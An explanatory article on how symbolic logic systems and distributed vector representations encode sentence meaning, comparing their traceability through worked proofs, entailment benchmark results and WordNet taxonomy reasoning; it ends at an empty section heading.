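# Interpretability of Symbolic and Distributed Representations in Language Understanding Systems

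## What are symbolic and distributed representations of meaning?

A language understanding system is a computer program that takes in text and performs a task that depends on the text's meaning, such as answering a question about it. Researchers call the internal form in which the program holds meaning a representation. A symbolic representation expresses meaning as discrete symbols that combine by explicit rules, as in a logical formula or a graph with labelled links. A distributed representation holds meaning as a pattern over many numbers, each of which helps represent many things. The large language models behind today's chatbots use distributed representations. Interpretability, in the broad sense, is the degree to which people can find out how a system got from the text to its answer, and the two kinds of representation have very different reputations for interpretability.

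A program might be given the one-sentence text "A hobby caught a swallow" and asked, "Did a bird catch something?" The answer is yes, because a hobby is a small, fast falcon that hunts swallows. But a hobby is also a pastime, and a swallow can be a gulp, so the program has to determine which senses apply. It could also give the right answer by accident. A swallow is a bird too, so a crude program that checked only whether the sentence mentioned a bird and catching would answer yes without using the fact that a hobby is a falcon.

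### The example in logic

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Logical Representations of Sentence Meaning*, use the term meaning representation for a formal structure that captures what a linguistic expression means, and semantic parsing for the process that turns sentences into such structures. They show one sentence, "I have a car", as a formula, as a graph and as a record with slots, all of which consist of symbols for the speaker, the car and the having. The formula is in first-order logic, which describes a world of objects, their properties and the relations among them. On the same pattern, the hobby sentence comes out as

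∃e,x,y  Catching(e) ∧ Catcher(e,x) ∧ HobbyFalcon(x) ∧ CaughtThing(e,y) ∧ SwallowBird(y)

In words: there is an event e, and there are things x and y, such that e is a catching, x does the catching, x is a hobby of the falcon kind, y is the thing caught, and y is a swallow of the bird kind. (The formula leaves out the past tense.) The question asks whether this holds:

∃e,x,y  Catching(e) ∧ Catcher(e,x) ∧ Bird(x) ∧ CaughtThing(e,y)

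The symbol Bird appears nowhere in the formula for the text. A program can bridge the gap if it also stores two general facts, that every hobby of this kind is a falcon and that every falcon is a bird:

∀x (HobbyFalcon(x) → Falcon(x))
∀x (Falcon(x) → Bird(x))

Facts like these make up a taxonomy, a hierarchy of concepts in which each link runs from a term to a more general one, called its hypernym. "Bird" is a hypernym of "falcon", for example. A well-known taxonomy is the noun part of WordNet, a hand-built database of English words. A program can use the text and the two facts to derive Bird(x) for the catcher, and then the question's formula, in a few steps that it can print as a proof. These premises entail the conclusion, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The program can't reach the conclusion by accident through the swallow, because the swallow is in the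 CaughtThing slot and the question asks for a bird in the Catcher slot.

Unlike the sentence, the formula is unambiguous. Jurafsky and Martin require this because a program cannot reason over a formula that might mean either of two things. The choice between HobbyFalcon and HobbyPastime must therefore come before any inference. A wrong choice still gives a well-formed formula, but the answer no longer follows from it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a system that finds no match may answer "no" only if its stored knowledge is complete, and otherwise must answer that it doesn't know. The English-looking names may help a person reading the derivation, but a program would reach the same conclusion with P17 in place of Bird.

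### The example in vectors

A vector is a list of numbers. The simplest way to turn words into vectors gives each word a coordinate of its own, with a 1 there and a 0 everywhere else. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a scheme with one computing element per entity local. In a distributed scheme, as they define it, a pattern over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2020), in *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, make the contrast concrete with a deliberately simple distributed scheme: they describe each word by its number of vowels, of consonants and of non-alphabetic marks. "Mouse" becomes (3 2 0), "cat" (1 2 0) and "a" (1 0 0). Here are both schemes for the hobby sentence, with y as a consonant:

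| | Local (one coordinate per word) | Distributed (vowels, consonants, other marks) |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1 0 0 0) | (1 0 0) |
| hobby | (0 1 0 0) | (1 4 0) |
| caught | (0 0 1 0) | (2 4 0) |
| swallow | (0 0 0 1) | (2 5 0) |
| sum for the sentence | (2 1 1 1) | (7 13 0) |

The letter counts need three numbers however large the vocabulary grows, while the local scheme needs one for each word in the vocabulary. Letter counts also allow degrees of similarity. "Mouse" is closer to "cat" than to "a", whereas in the local scheme any two different words are equally far apart. However, different words can have the same letter counts. "Eats" and "some" share the vector (2 2 0) in Ferrone and Zanzotto's example, and "falcon" would share (2 4 0) with "caught".

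Similarity in letter counts has nothing to do with meaning. A distributional representation does better by describing a word through the contexts in which it occurs. Ferrone and Zanzotto take a corpus of three sentences ("a cat catches a mouse", "a dog eats a mouse", "a dog catches a cat") and count each word's immediate neighbours. "Cat" has "a" beside it twice and "catches" once. "Dog" has those same neighbours plus "eats", and "mouse" has only "a", twice. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is about 0.91 for cat and dog and 0.89 for cat and mouse. The difference is small, but three sentences provide little data. Ferrone and Zanzotto treat distributional representations as a special case of distributed ones and attribute the confusingly similar names to historical accident. In a large corpus, "hobby" would have neighbours from both birdwatching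 and stamp collecting, and a scheme with one vector per word has to combine them.

In the first version of the survey, which had almost the same title, Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017) proposed interpretability and composability as two tests of how far such vectors depart from symbols. They use "interpretability" in a narrower sense, to mean the possibility of decoding a vector back into symbols, and treat it as a matter of degree. They call a representation human-interpretable if each dimension has a specific meaning, and decodable if a procedure can turn it back into symbols, even if its numbers are obscure.

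Having meaningful dimensions and being decodable are separate properties. In Ferrone and Zanzotto's toy scheme, every dimension of the letter counts has a meaning, but nobody can decode (2 4 0) with certainty because it might be "falcon" or "caught". Multiplying the local vectors by a suitable matrix of random numbers instead produces dimensions that mean nothing, but multiplying by the transposed matrix approximately recovers the original. Ferrone and Zanzotto criticize word2vec, a popular method for learning word vectors, because its dimensions have no particular meaning and its training does not make it invertible. They also criticize embedding layers, the tables through which words enter a neural network, because these come without a decoder. That seems a little harsh, since anyone who has the table can usually look up which row a vector came from. Decoding becomes harder once the network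 has mixed the vectors.

Representations are composable if fixed rules can build larger ones from basic ones and inverse rules can take them apart again. The formula is composable because HobbyFalcon remains unaltered inside the longer expression. Sums of vectors are not composable, because "A hobby caught a swallow" and "A swallow caught a hobby" have the same sum, which leaves no way to tell who caught whom. But distributed representations need not be sums. Hinton and colleagues described a network with one group of units for the agent of a relation and another for the patient. Representing the hobby in the agent group and the swallow in the patient group would keep the roles apart. They also warned against treating distributed representations as an alternative to symbolic schemes such as semantic networks, and preferred to see them as one way of implementing such schemes.

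### From vectors to an answer

A present-day language model starts from embeddings, which are learned vectors that represent words, sentences or concepts. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with 50 numbers, beginning 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095, none of them labelled. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, according to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, components called attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at "swallow" can take in information from "hobby" and "caught". A small neural network then does further computation on the result. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the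 process repeats. After the question about the bird, "Yes" should be a likely next token, because the training text included many questions with their answers. No programmer enters the fact that a hobby is a falcon, so if the model uses that fact, it is stored somewhere in the numbers learned during training.

### Traceability, faithfulness and guarantees

Traceability means being able to follow an answer back to the inputs, stored facts and steps that produced it. In the formula version of the example, these are the sentence, the two taxonomy facts and the derivation. In a language model, they would be particular tokens, trained parameters and intermediate vectors.

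An explanation is an account offered to a person, and it may or may not match the trace. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that they say researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Suppose a program answers yes to the bird question because the word "swallow" is in the text, and then prints: "A hobby is a falcon, and falcons are birds." The answer is right and the explanation is true, but the explanation is unfaithful because the program didn't reach its answer that way. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They doubt that neural models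 can have strictly faithful explanations and prefer to measure faithfulness by degree.

A guarantee is a statement that holds for every case that meets stated conditions, so a good score on a test set is not a guarantee. The standard guarantees concern solvers, which are programs that decide or prove what follows from a set of formulas. A solver is sound if everything it derives follows from its premises, and complete if it can derive everything that follows from them. Neither property is worth much alone, because a program that derives nothing is sound and one that derives every formula is complete. Both properties concern the step from formulas to other formulas, so they do not guarantee that HobbyFalcon was the right reading of the word.

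Researchers have to look for a language model's process inside its vectors, because outward behaviour can be misleading. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, describes a program that correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative, but contains only a list of words such as "great" and "hate" with a label for each. One tool for looking inside is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a property off another model's vectors, such as whether the catcher in the text is a bird. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In an intervention, the researcher changes a vector inside the running model and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For example, removing the "bird" property should weaken the "yes" answer. Researchers use the term "feature" for a direction in the vector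 space that they take to stand for one property.

### A short history

Both ideas date from the mid-twentieth century. Jurafsky and Martin trace the prediction of text to Claude Shannon's work around 1950, and the idea of meanings as points in space to the psychologist Charles Osgood a few years later. Noam Chomsky then argued against statistical models of language, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert against neural models. Their arguments helped turn the field towards explicit symbolic structure, which dominated from about 1965 to the early 1990s. MYCIN, a medical program of that era, could show users which rules had led to a diagnosis. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano note in *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review, that such programs also proved brittle and hard to extend.

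According to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Liu, Lin and Sun, 2020), Geoffrey Hinton set out the idea of distributed representation in a 1984 technical report, which became the 1986 chapter with McClelland and Rumelhart. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) examined how networks might learn such representations. Language processing adopted the idea slowly. Yoshua Bengio's 2003 neural language model represented words as fairly short vectors of real numbers, and word2vec, which was simpler and more efficient, made the approach popular in 2013. The transformer, the layered design of current language models, came in 2017, and from about 2019 researchers found that they could get an answer by typing a question and letting the model continue the text. Successive drafts of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook show how far the field has moved. *Logical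 Representations of Sentence Meaning* was chapter 15 in September 2021 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021). In the August 2026 release it is Appendix H, published only on the web, followed by WordNet as Appendix I, and the main text has gained a half-finished chapter on interpretability.

Other researchers have combined language models with solvers. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a problem into a symbolic language, a step known as autoformalization when the target is logic, and a deterministic solver does the reasoning. According to the paper, this reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition is hard to meet. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) cites 2024 work in which even the most advanced models made systematic errors on single sentences. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) go beyond prompting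 and train a model to write its own calls to solvers. They reward it separately for a correct final answer and for a formula that a solver finds logically equivalent to the reference formula. The penalty for a wrong answer is slightly larger than the reward for a right one, and there is no penalty for "I don't know".

The common view that symbols are transparent and vectors opaque needs testing. Stan and colleagues contrast the traceable inferences of early symbolic systems with the "opaque black-boxes" of deep learning, but they add that symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability, which depends heavily on how large a set of rules is and how its makers write and present it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence like any other. Hinton and colleagues warned that even people who put every connection into a network by hand may be mistaken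 in thinking they understand its behaviour. Vectors can be decodable even when no single dimension means anything. The common view also conflates traceability, faithfulness and guarantees, although a system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a sound solver with a million stored facts may produce a derivation that is correct at every step but far too long for anyone to read.

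## How does a symbolic system trace an answer to its premises?

The derivation for the hobby example is short enough to give in full, from the English sentence to the last line of the proof. It starts with a parser. Bos (2014), in *Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment?*, describes Nutcracker, a system whose grammar gives each word a category. The category determines what piece of formula the word contributes and how that piece combines with its neighbours. The pieces are formulas with gaps, and the parser builds the meaning of the sentence by filling them. If λ marks a gap, some of the pieces for "A hobby caught a swallow" look like this:

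| Words | Piece of formula |
|---|---|
| hobby | λx. HobbyFalcon(x) |
| a | λP. λQ. ∃x (P(x) ∧ Q(x)) |
| a hobby | λQ. ∃x (HobbyFalcon(x) ∧ Q(x)) |
| caught a swallow | λx. ∃e,y (Catching(e) ∧ Catcher(e,x) ∧ CaughtThing(e,y) ∧ SwallowBird(y)) |

When "caught a swallow" fills the gap Q in "a hobby", the result is equivalent to the formula given earlier for the text. Every symbol in it comes from a word or from the word order. The choice of grammatical analysis is harder to trace. Nutcracker's parser is statistical, so it picks the analysis that seems most likely given its training data, and the proof starts from that analysis without justifying it.

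### A proof by contradiction

Solvers often prove an answer by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction. Resolution does this with one rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". The rule is valid because B must hold if A is false, and C must hold if A is true. The solver first rewrites everything as clauses, which are statements joined by "or". It also names the things that exist according to the text, using e1 for the event, h for the hobby and s for the swallow. Variables such as x remain only in general statements, where the solver may replace them with any name.

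| Line | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catching(e1) | text |
| 2 | Catcher(e1,h) | text |
| 3 | HobbyFalcon(h) | text |
| 4 | CaughtThing(e1,s) | text |
| 5 | SwallowBird(s) | text |
| 6 | ¬HobbyFalcon(x) ∨ Falcon(x) | stored fact: every hobby is a falcon |
| 7 | ¬Falcon(x) ∨ Bird(x) | stored fact: every falcon is a bird |
| 8 | ¬SwallowBird(x) ∨ Bird(x) | stored fact: every swallow is a bird |
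| 9 | ¬Catching(e) ∨ ¬Catcher(e,x) ∨ ¬Bird(x) ∨ ¬CaughtThing(e,y) | the question, negated |
| 10 | ¬Catcher(e1,x) ∨ ¬Bird(x) ∨ ¬CaughtThing(e1,y) | 1 and 9, with e = e1 |
| 11 | ¬Bird(h) ∨ ¬CaughtThing(e1,y) | 2 and 10, with x = h |
| 12 | ¬Bird(h) | 4 and 11, with y = s |
| 13 | ¬Falcon(h) | 7 and 12, with x = h |
| 14 | ¬HobbyFalcon(h) | 6 and 13, with x = h |
| 15 | (empty clause) | 3 and 14 |

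An empty clause has no part that could be true, so lines 1 to 9 cannot all hold. Anyone who accepts the text and the stored facts must reject line 9, so the answer to the question is yes.

A reader can work back from line 15 to collect every premise the proof used: lines 1 to 4, the facts that hobbies are falcons and falcons are birds, and the negated question. The proof doesn't use the two clauses about swallows (lines 5 and 8), so it would be the same if the hobby had caught a moth.

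The seven clauses that the proof used can't all be true together, but any six of them can, so they form a minimal conflicting set. Without the fact that falcons are birds, the solver can't reach the empty clause. Alongside its prover, Nutcracker runs a model builder, which looks for a situation that makes the text true and the conclusion false. With that fact missing, it would soon find one in which a falcon that is not a bird catches a swallow. Such a counterexample shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, whereas a failed search for a proof might only mean that the prover ran out of time. To answer "no", the system would have to prove that the text contradicts the conclusion.

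Finding a minimal set can take extra solver runs. A solver normally stops at its first proof, which may use unnecessary premises, so a program has to delete premises one at a time and rerun the solver to see whether the contradiction remains. Even a premise in a minimal set may not be necessary for the answer. If the taxonomy also had a direct link from "hobby" to "bird", there would be two minimal sets, one that goes through "falcon" and one that doesn't. Deleting the fact that falcons are birds would then leave the answer unchanged. Predicting the effect of a deletion requires all the minimal sets, and a single proof gives at most one.

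A minimal conflicting set can also reveal a "yes" that has nothing to do with the question. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Bos gives the text "A fan is a useful instrument". If a system takes "fan" to mean an admirer and has stored the fact that people are not instruments, the text contradicts that fact and any conclusion follows. The hobby sentence would cause the same problem if a system took "hobby" to mean a pastime and had stored the fact that pastimes can't catch things. The solver would still answer yes, but the minimal conflicting set would not include the negated question. Nutcracker guards against this by testing the text and the conclusion separately for consistency, and it makes no prediction if either test fails.

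### What the choice of representation allows

First-order logic forces the parser to settle matters that English leaves open. "Every hobby caught a swallow" has two readings, which differ in the scope of "every" and "a". With Caught(x,y) as shorthand for the event and its two participants, they are:

∀x (HobbyFalcon(x) → ∃y (SwallowBird(y) ∧ Caught(x,y)))
∃y (SwallowBird(y) ∧ ∀x (HobbyFalcon(x) → Caught(x,y)))

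The upper formula allows a different swallow for each hobby. The lower one requires a single swallow that every hobby caught, and only this reading lets a solver conclude that such a swallow exists.

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) writes a sentence as a graph, with a node for each concept and labelled links for roles such as catcher and thing caught. It dominates semantic parsing, and *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations* (Zhang, Bouma and Bos, 2024) attributes this to its simple graphs and large supply of annotated data. An AMR graph is enough for the running example, because a program can follow the catcher link to "hobby" and look that up in a taxonomy. But AMR has no universal quantifier. It attaches "every" to the noun as a modifier, like an adjective, and uses the same graph for both readings of "Every hobby caught a swallow". A solver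 that treats the graph as a list of facts can't apply the sentence to a particular hobby without further rules for "every". *Semantic Hypergraphs* (Menezes and Roth, 2019) objects that AMR removes all ambiguity and so makes every misunderstanding catastrophic. The objection is fair for word senses, but AMR leaves scope ambiguous.

How much correct scope matters depends on the texts. Bos's system mostly assigned scope by word order, and he had never seen an example in the existing entailment test sets where the correct scope changed the answer. Those sets contain few of the sentences with "every", "most" and "few" that are common in logic textbooks.

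Discourse representation structures (DRSs), which both Nutcracker and Zhang and colleagues use, are usually drawn as boxes. Each box lists the things under discussion and what holds of them. If the text continues "It was hungry", the hobby is still on the list and "it" can refer to it, whereas the variable x in the first-order formula has no meaning outside its own sentence. Boxes can also be nested, which separates what someone thinks from what is true. A solver must not conclude from "John thinks that Mary smokes" that Mary smokes. Bos translates the boxes into first-order logic with an extra slot in each predicate for the situation in which it holds. Mary's smoking then holds in the situation John has in mind, and the prover needs a further rule, such as one for "know", to conclude that it holds in the actual world.

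Nutcracker can prove that Monica Meadows is in stable condition from the sentence "Authorities say Monica Meadows … is in stable condition", using a rule that whatever someone says is true. Bos concedes that the rule is wrong in general, since people lie, but finds that it works for most newspaper examples. The trace includes this rule among the premises, so a reader who disagrees with it can reject the conclusion too.

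Translating adjectives such as "small" into first-order logic can produce contradictions. *Natural Solution to FraCaS Entailment Problems* (Abzianidze, 2016) discusses the premises "All elephants are large animals" and "Dumbo is a small elephant". The usual translation makes Dumbo both small and large, and any conclusion follows from that contradiction. Abzianidze's prover, LangPro, uses a higher-order logic in which "small" relates a thing to a comparison class. Dumbo can then be small for an elephant and large for an animal, and LangPro correctly proves that he is not a small animal.

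### Reasoning on the sentence itself

Natural logic avoids most of the translation into formal logic. It replaces words in a sentence with more general or more specific ones, and a word's position determines which replacements are allowed. In *MonaLog*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) set out to build the simplest such system that could handle a real test set. MonaLog marks each word with an arrow, which points up if a more general word can replace it and down if a more specific one can.

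"Some" puts an upward arrow on its noun. "Some hobby caught a swallow" means that the set of hobbies and the set of swallow-catchers overlap. Every hobby is a bird, so the set of birds also overlaps with the set of swallow-catchers, and "Some bird caught a swallow" follows. The reverse inference fails because the bird might have been a kestrel.

"Every" puts a downward arrow on its noun. "Every bird has feathers" places all birds in the set of feathered things, and hobbies are birds, so "Every hobby has feathers" follows. The reverse fails here too. "Every hobby hunts swallows" does not entail "Every bird hunts swallows", because the premise doesn't cover other birds, such as penguins. The rest of the sentence keeps its upward arrow, so "Every bird caught a swallow" entails "Every hobby caught something", with "bird" narrowed to "hobby" and "a swallow" broadened to "something".

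For the running example, the whole proof is:

A hobby caught a swallow.
A bird caught a swallow.
A bird caught something.

Each line follows from the one above by a single replacement, and anyone who reads English can check it. Hu and colleagues present this readability as a main advantage over systems that translate sentences into logical forms. However, small changes of wording can stop the search. A word-by-word comparison fails on "A swallow was caught by a hobby" until another program puts the sentence into the active voice, and Hu and colleagues name such variation as MonaLog's main obstacle. Natural logic systems of this kind also tend to work from one premise at a time.

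LangPro avoids the restriction to one premise by combining natural logic with proof by contradiction. The prover looks for a situation in which the premise is true and the conclusion false (Abzianidze, 2020, *Learning as Abduction*). For the hobby example, it would suppose that "A hobby caught a swallow" is true and "A bird caught something" is false. Then some individual c is a hobby and caught a swallow. Since no bird caught anything, either c is not a bird or c caught nothing. The first possibility contradicts the link from "hobby" to "bird", and the second contradicts c having caught a swallow. Because both branches fail, there is no counterexample, and the conclusion follows from the premise. LangPro can print this proof as a tree, and the printed examples leave out steps that didn't contribute to the result.

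The tree is only as reliable as the links between words. LangPro treats one word as more general than another if this holds for any pair of their senses in WordNet, without working out which sense is meant (Abzianidze, 2017). With all senses allowed, "A hobby caught a swallow" would therefore entail both "A bird caught a swallow" and "A pastime caught a swallow". A user can restrict each word to its most frequent senses, but the falcon is the third noun sense of "hobby" in WordNet, so a limit of two would remove the bird and keep the pastime. MonaLog instead adds a WordNet link only if both words occur in the pair of sentences it is comparing.

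### How well logic-based systems did

Entailment tests consist of pairs of texts that people have labeled. In the three-way version, the label is entailment if the second text follows from the first, contradiction if it contradicts the first, and neutral if it does neither. For a logic-based system, precision is normally the share of its claimed entailments and contradictions that are correct. Recall is the share of actual entailments and contradictions that it finds.

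Nutcracker grew out of work that Johan Bos and Katja Markert published in 2005. Without stored background knowledge, it found only 61 proofs on 3,200 pairs from two collections of real-world text, and 54 of them (88.5%) were correct. Adding rules from WordNet produced 12 more proofs, 11 of them correct. Also adding rules for verbs such as "know" and rules learned from example pairs raised the total gain to 52 proofs, 46 of them correct.

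Proofs are few because one missing fact or misparsed phrase is enough to block one. Those that are found are mostly right because a wrong proof usually needs a false premise or a misreading that happens to connect the two texts. Researchers have disagreed about what blocks proofs most often. Bill MacCartney and colleagues argued in 2006 that few sentences could be translated accurately into logic. Bos replied that his parser produced a formula for nearly 98% of the examples and that the real bottleneck was background knowledge. But the 98% figure doesn't show that the translations were accurate, since, as Bos himself says, a parser can produce a formula that is wrong.

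Evidence from SICK, a collection of about 10,000 pairs of simple sentences based largely on picture captions, points more to parsing errors than to missing knowledge. In *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning*, Abzianidze found that WordNet seemed to supply enough of the "is a kind of" links for these sentences, and that parsing errors often caused the missed proofs. A common error was to attach a phrase to the wrong word, such as taking "into a bowl" to describe the egg instead of the cracking. Both explanations may be right for their own material, since news stories require more world knowledge than captions do.

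LangPro's results on the SICK test set show the same imbalance as Nutcracker's, though its scores are much higher. Of 2,134 pairs labelled as entailments or contradictions, it got 1,303 right. It missed 612 of the 1,414 entailments, but only 33 of the proofs it found disagreed with the labels. Some of its mistakes come from word senses. On the development data, for example, it proved that a person folding a sheet was folding a piece of paper, presumably because "sheet" can mean a piece of paper.

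The table's percentages are for the original SICK labels and come from Abzianidze, Hu and colleagues, and *NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021). BERT is a neural language model from 2018, and ccg2lambda is a logic-based system that here also used proofs to find phrases with matching meanings.

| System | Kind | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangPro | logic | 97.5 | 61.1 | 82.5 |
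| LangPro, trained on data (2020) | logic | 94.3 | 67.9 | 84.4 |
| ccg2lambda (2018) | logic | 84.2 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| MonaLog | logic | 83.8 | 70.7 | 77.2 |
| BERT | neural | 86.8 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| MonaLog with BERT | hybrid | 83.1 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| NeuralLog | hybrid | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.3 |

On a corrected version of SICK, MonaLog's precision was 98.5% for entailments and 95.0% for contradictions. The overall precision that Hu and colleagues report is lower because they average over all three labels, including neutral. The trained LangPro found more proofs than the earlier version but was somewhat less precise. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) counts LangPro and ccg2lambda as the only logic-based systems to have reached human-level accuracy on SICK, about 84%.

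FraCaS suits such systems better. Its 346 problems resemble exercises in a logic textbook, and almost half have more than one premise. LangPro reached 87% accuracy on the sections researchers usually use. However, Abzianidze wrote some of LangPro's rules while looking at those problems, so the score shows that the logic can express these inferences but is weak evidence of how well it handles new ones.

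BERT did better than the purely logical systems on SICK, but it did badly on tests built around logical words. On a set of 5,382 pairs about monotonicity (the upward and downward replacements described above), Chen and colleagues report that BERT scored 82.7% on upward cases and 22.8% on downward ones. BERT may have learned to accept a more general word wherever it appeared. Extra training examples raised the downward score to 70.3%, while NeuralLog scored 93.9%. In *Hy-NLI*, Kalouli, Crouch and de Paiva (2020) tested BERT on 40,000 pairs that depend on word order, "not", "more" and "less". BERT scored 50.2%, no better than always giving the most common label, while their symbolic component scored 90.8%. MonaLog, which is also logic-based, scored only 16% on the same pairs.

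These results led researchers to build hybrids, whose answers are somewhat harder to trace. Hy-NLI trains a classifier to choose between the symbolic component's answer and BERT's for each sentence pair. Its accuracy averaged 81.5% over three test sets, compared with 80.3% for the symbolic component alone and 61.4% for BERT. When the classifier chooses BERT, there is no derivation to inspect. NeuralLog instead searches for a path of small edits from one sentence to the other. Some edits are natural-logic replacements, and others substitute a phrase that a neural model scores above 0.85 as a paraphrase. For example, "tall man" and "man who is tall" score 0.98. A reader can see that the system treated two phrases as equivalent, but the only recorded reason is the score. Both kinds of edit improve accuracy, which on SICK fell from 90.3% to 71.4% without the neural paraphrases and to 74.7% without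 the monotonicity rules.

The neural scores are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT is far smaller than present-day language models, which handle short inferences of this kind with little difficulty. SICK's labels are also too unreliable to measure the improvement well. When Hu and colleagues rechecked 409 labels that another team had corrected, they agreed with only 246 of the corrections.

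## What does a hypernym hierarchy guarantee?

The proof that a bird caught something rested on two stored facts: every hobby (the bird of prey) is a falcon, and every falcon is a bird. A solver does not check such facts, so the answer is only as reliable as the taxonomy they come from. Nutcracker, LangPro and MonaLog drew on WordNet, which a group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University started in 1985.

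*Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes a database that arranges words by meaning instead of spelling. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share a meaning. For example, {board, plank} stands for one meaning of "board" and {board, committee} for another. A word belongs to one synset for each of its meanings, or senses. "Hobby" has three noun senses: the pastime (written hobby.n.01), a toy horse (hobby.n.02) and the falcon (hobby.n.03). Where synonyms don't distinguish the senses well enough, the lexicographers add a short definition, called a gloss.

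Hypernym links run between synsets, not between words. The test for a link is whether native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a kind of y". From the falcon sense of "hobby", the links lead upwards like this:

hobby → falcon → hawk → bird of prey (or raptor) → bird → vertebrate → chordate → animal → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity

Most meanings have a single hypernym, but some have more. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (Georgiev and Georgiev, 2025) counts 82,192 noun meanings and 84,505 hypernym links in WordNet 3.1. A strict tree of that size would have 82,191 links, so the other 2,314 must give some meanings an extra hypernym. For example, Miller and colleagues mention the piano, which is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture.

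### Transitivity and inheritance

If every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. This property is called transitivity, and it holds for chains of any length. WordNet therefore doesn't need a direct link from "hobby" to "bird", because a program can follow the four links between them.

Inheritance applies the same principle to properties. Whatever is true of every bird is true of every hobby, so a database can store "has a beak" once, under "bird", instead of repeating it for each kind of bird. But WordNet contains few properties to inherit. Miller and colleagues distinguish attributes (a canary is small and yellow), parts (it has a beak and wings) and functions (it sings and flies). By 1993 the lexicographers had coded only the parts as links, so a program could not use those links to infer that a hobby flies.

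Both guarantees depend on every link in the chain being correct. If 99% of a taxonomy's links were correct and the errors fell at random, a chain of four links, such as the one from "hobby" to "bird", would be entirely correct about 96% of the time, and the full chain of 13 links to "entity" about 88% of the time. An error high in the hierarchy affects more chains. Miller and colleagues note a general tendency to attach features too high. For instance, if "vehicle" had wheels as a part, sleds would inherit wheels, so the lexicographers created a separate synset for wheeled vehicles.

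### Senses and links

Transitivity applies to senses, so a program that follows words instead can draw false conclusions. An oak is a tree and a tree is a plant, but "plant" can also mean a factory, so the program could conclude that an oak is a factory. WordNet's own links avoid this mistake because they connect synsets, but a program can still start at the wrong synset. If a parser chooses the pastime sense of "hobby" when the text means the falcon, the chain leads to "activity" and never reaches "bird".

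The links must mean "every A is a B", but the English phrase "is a" can also join an individual to a class. A program that treats membership of a class as inclusion of one class in another could conclude from "This bird is a hobby" and "The hobby is a species" that this bird is a species. Of the two relations, only inclusion is transitive. Early versions of WordNet used the same link for both, while later versions mark instances separately. Open English Wordnet, its volunteer-maintained successor, moved proper nouns into a separate resource in its 2025 edition.

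Another kind of error is to confuse what a thing is with a role it plays. Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty designed a method called OntoClean to detect such errors. Its users ask, for each category, whether a member could leave it and still exist. A canary can stop being a pet but can't stop being a canary, so OntoClean forbids a link from "canary" up to "pet", even if nearly every canary the lexicographer has come across is a pet. A link from "pet" up to "animal" is fine. Researchers have used OntoClean to reorganize WordNet's top levels. In 2003 Aldo Gangemi, Guarino and colleagues published an alignment of WordNet with DOLCE, a small set of very general categories, such as objects, events and qualities, with formal definitions. The makers of WebKB-2, a shared knowledge base, also corrected WordNet 1.7 before using it. WordNet's faults included concepts placed below two mutually exclusive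 categories.

Repairs at the top leave most of the lower links unchanged. One link in the hobby's chain is doubtful because WordNet places falcons below hawks, whereas ornithologists put them in separate families. A solver that relies on this link would answer yes to "Did a hawk catch something?" Many English speakers would agree, but a birdwatcher might not. The answer about birds is unaffected, since falcons are birds whether or not they are hawks.

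### Exceptions

Ostriches and penguins don't fly. This affects the inheritance of properties but not the hobby proof, because an ostrich is still a bird. If a database stores "birds fly" as a strict rule, a program will conclude that ostriches fly. If the database also contains the fact that ostriches don't fly, a classical solver can derive any statement from the contradiction.

The usual remedy is to treat "birds fly" as a default that more specific information overrides. A program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion if the fact that Tweety is an ostrich is added. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which cannot happen in first-order logic.

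Defaults can also conflict when neither is more specific. Suppose that falcons normally avoid people and that birds trained by falconers normally do not. A trained hobby falls under both defaults. A program can settle on one consistent set of conclusions (the credulous approach) or accept only the conclusions that all such sets share (the skeptical approach). *Resolving Ambiguity in Nonmonotonic Inheritance Hierarchies* (Stein, 1991) gives a theory of inheritance that is sound and complete relative to a formal definition of what a hierarchy with exceptions means. A program can compute both the credulous and the skeptical conclusions of this theory in polynomial time. Stein also proved that theories that work by following paths through the hierarchy can't express truly skeptical inheritance. Guarantees are therefore still possible when there are exceptions, but they are weaker because they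 cover only what is reasonable to conclude by default, and a particular bird may still be an exception.

### How people classify things

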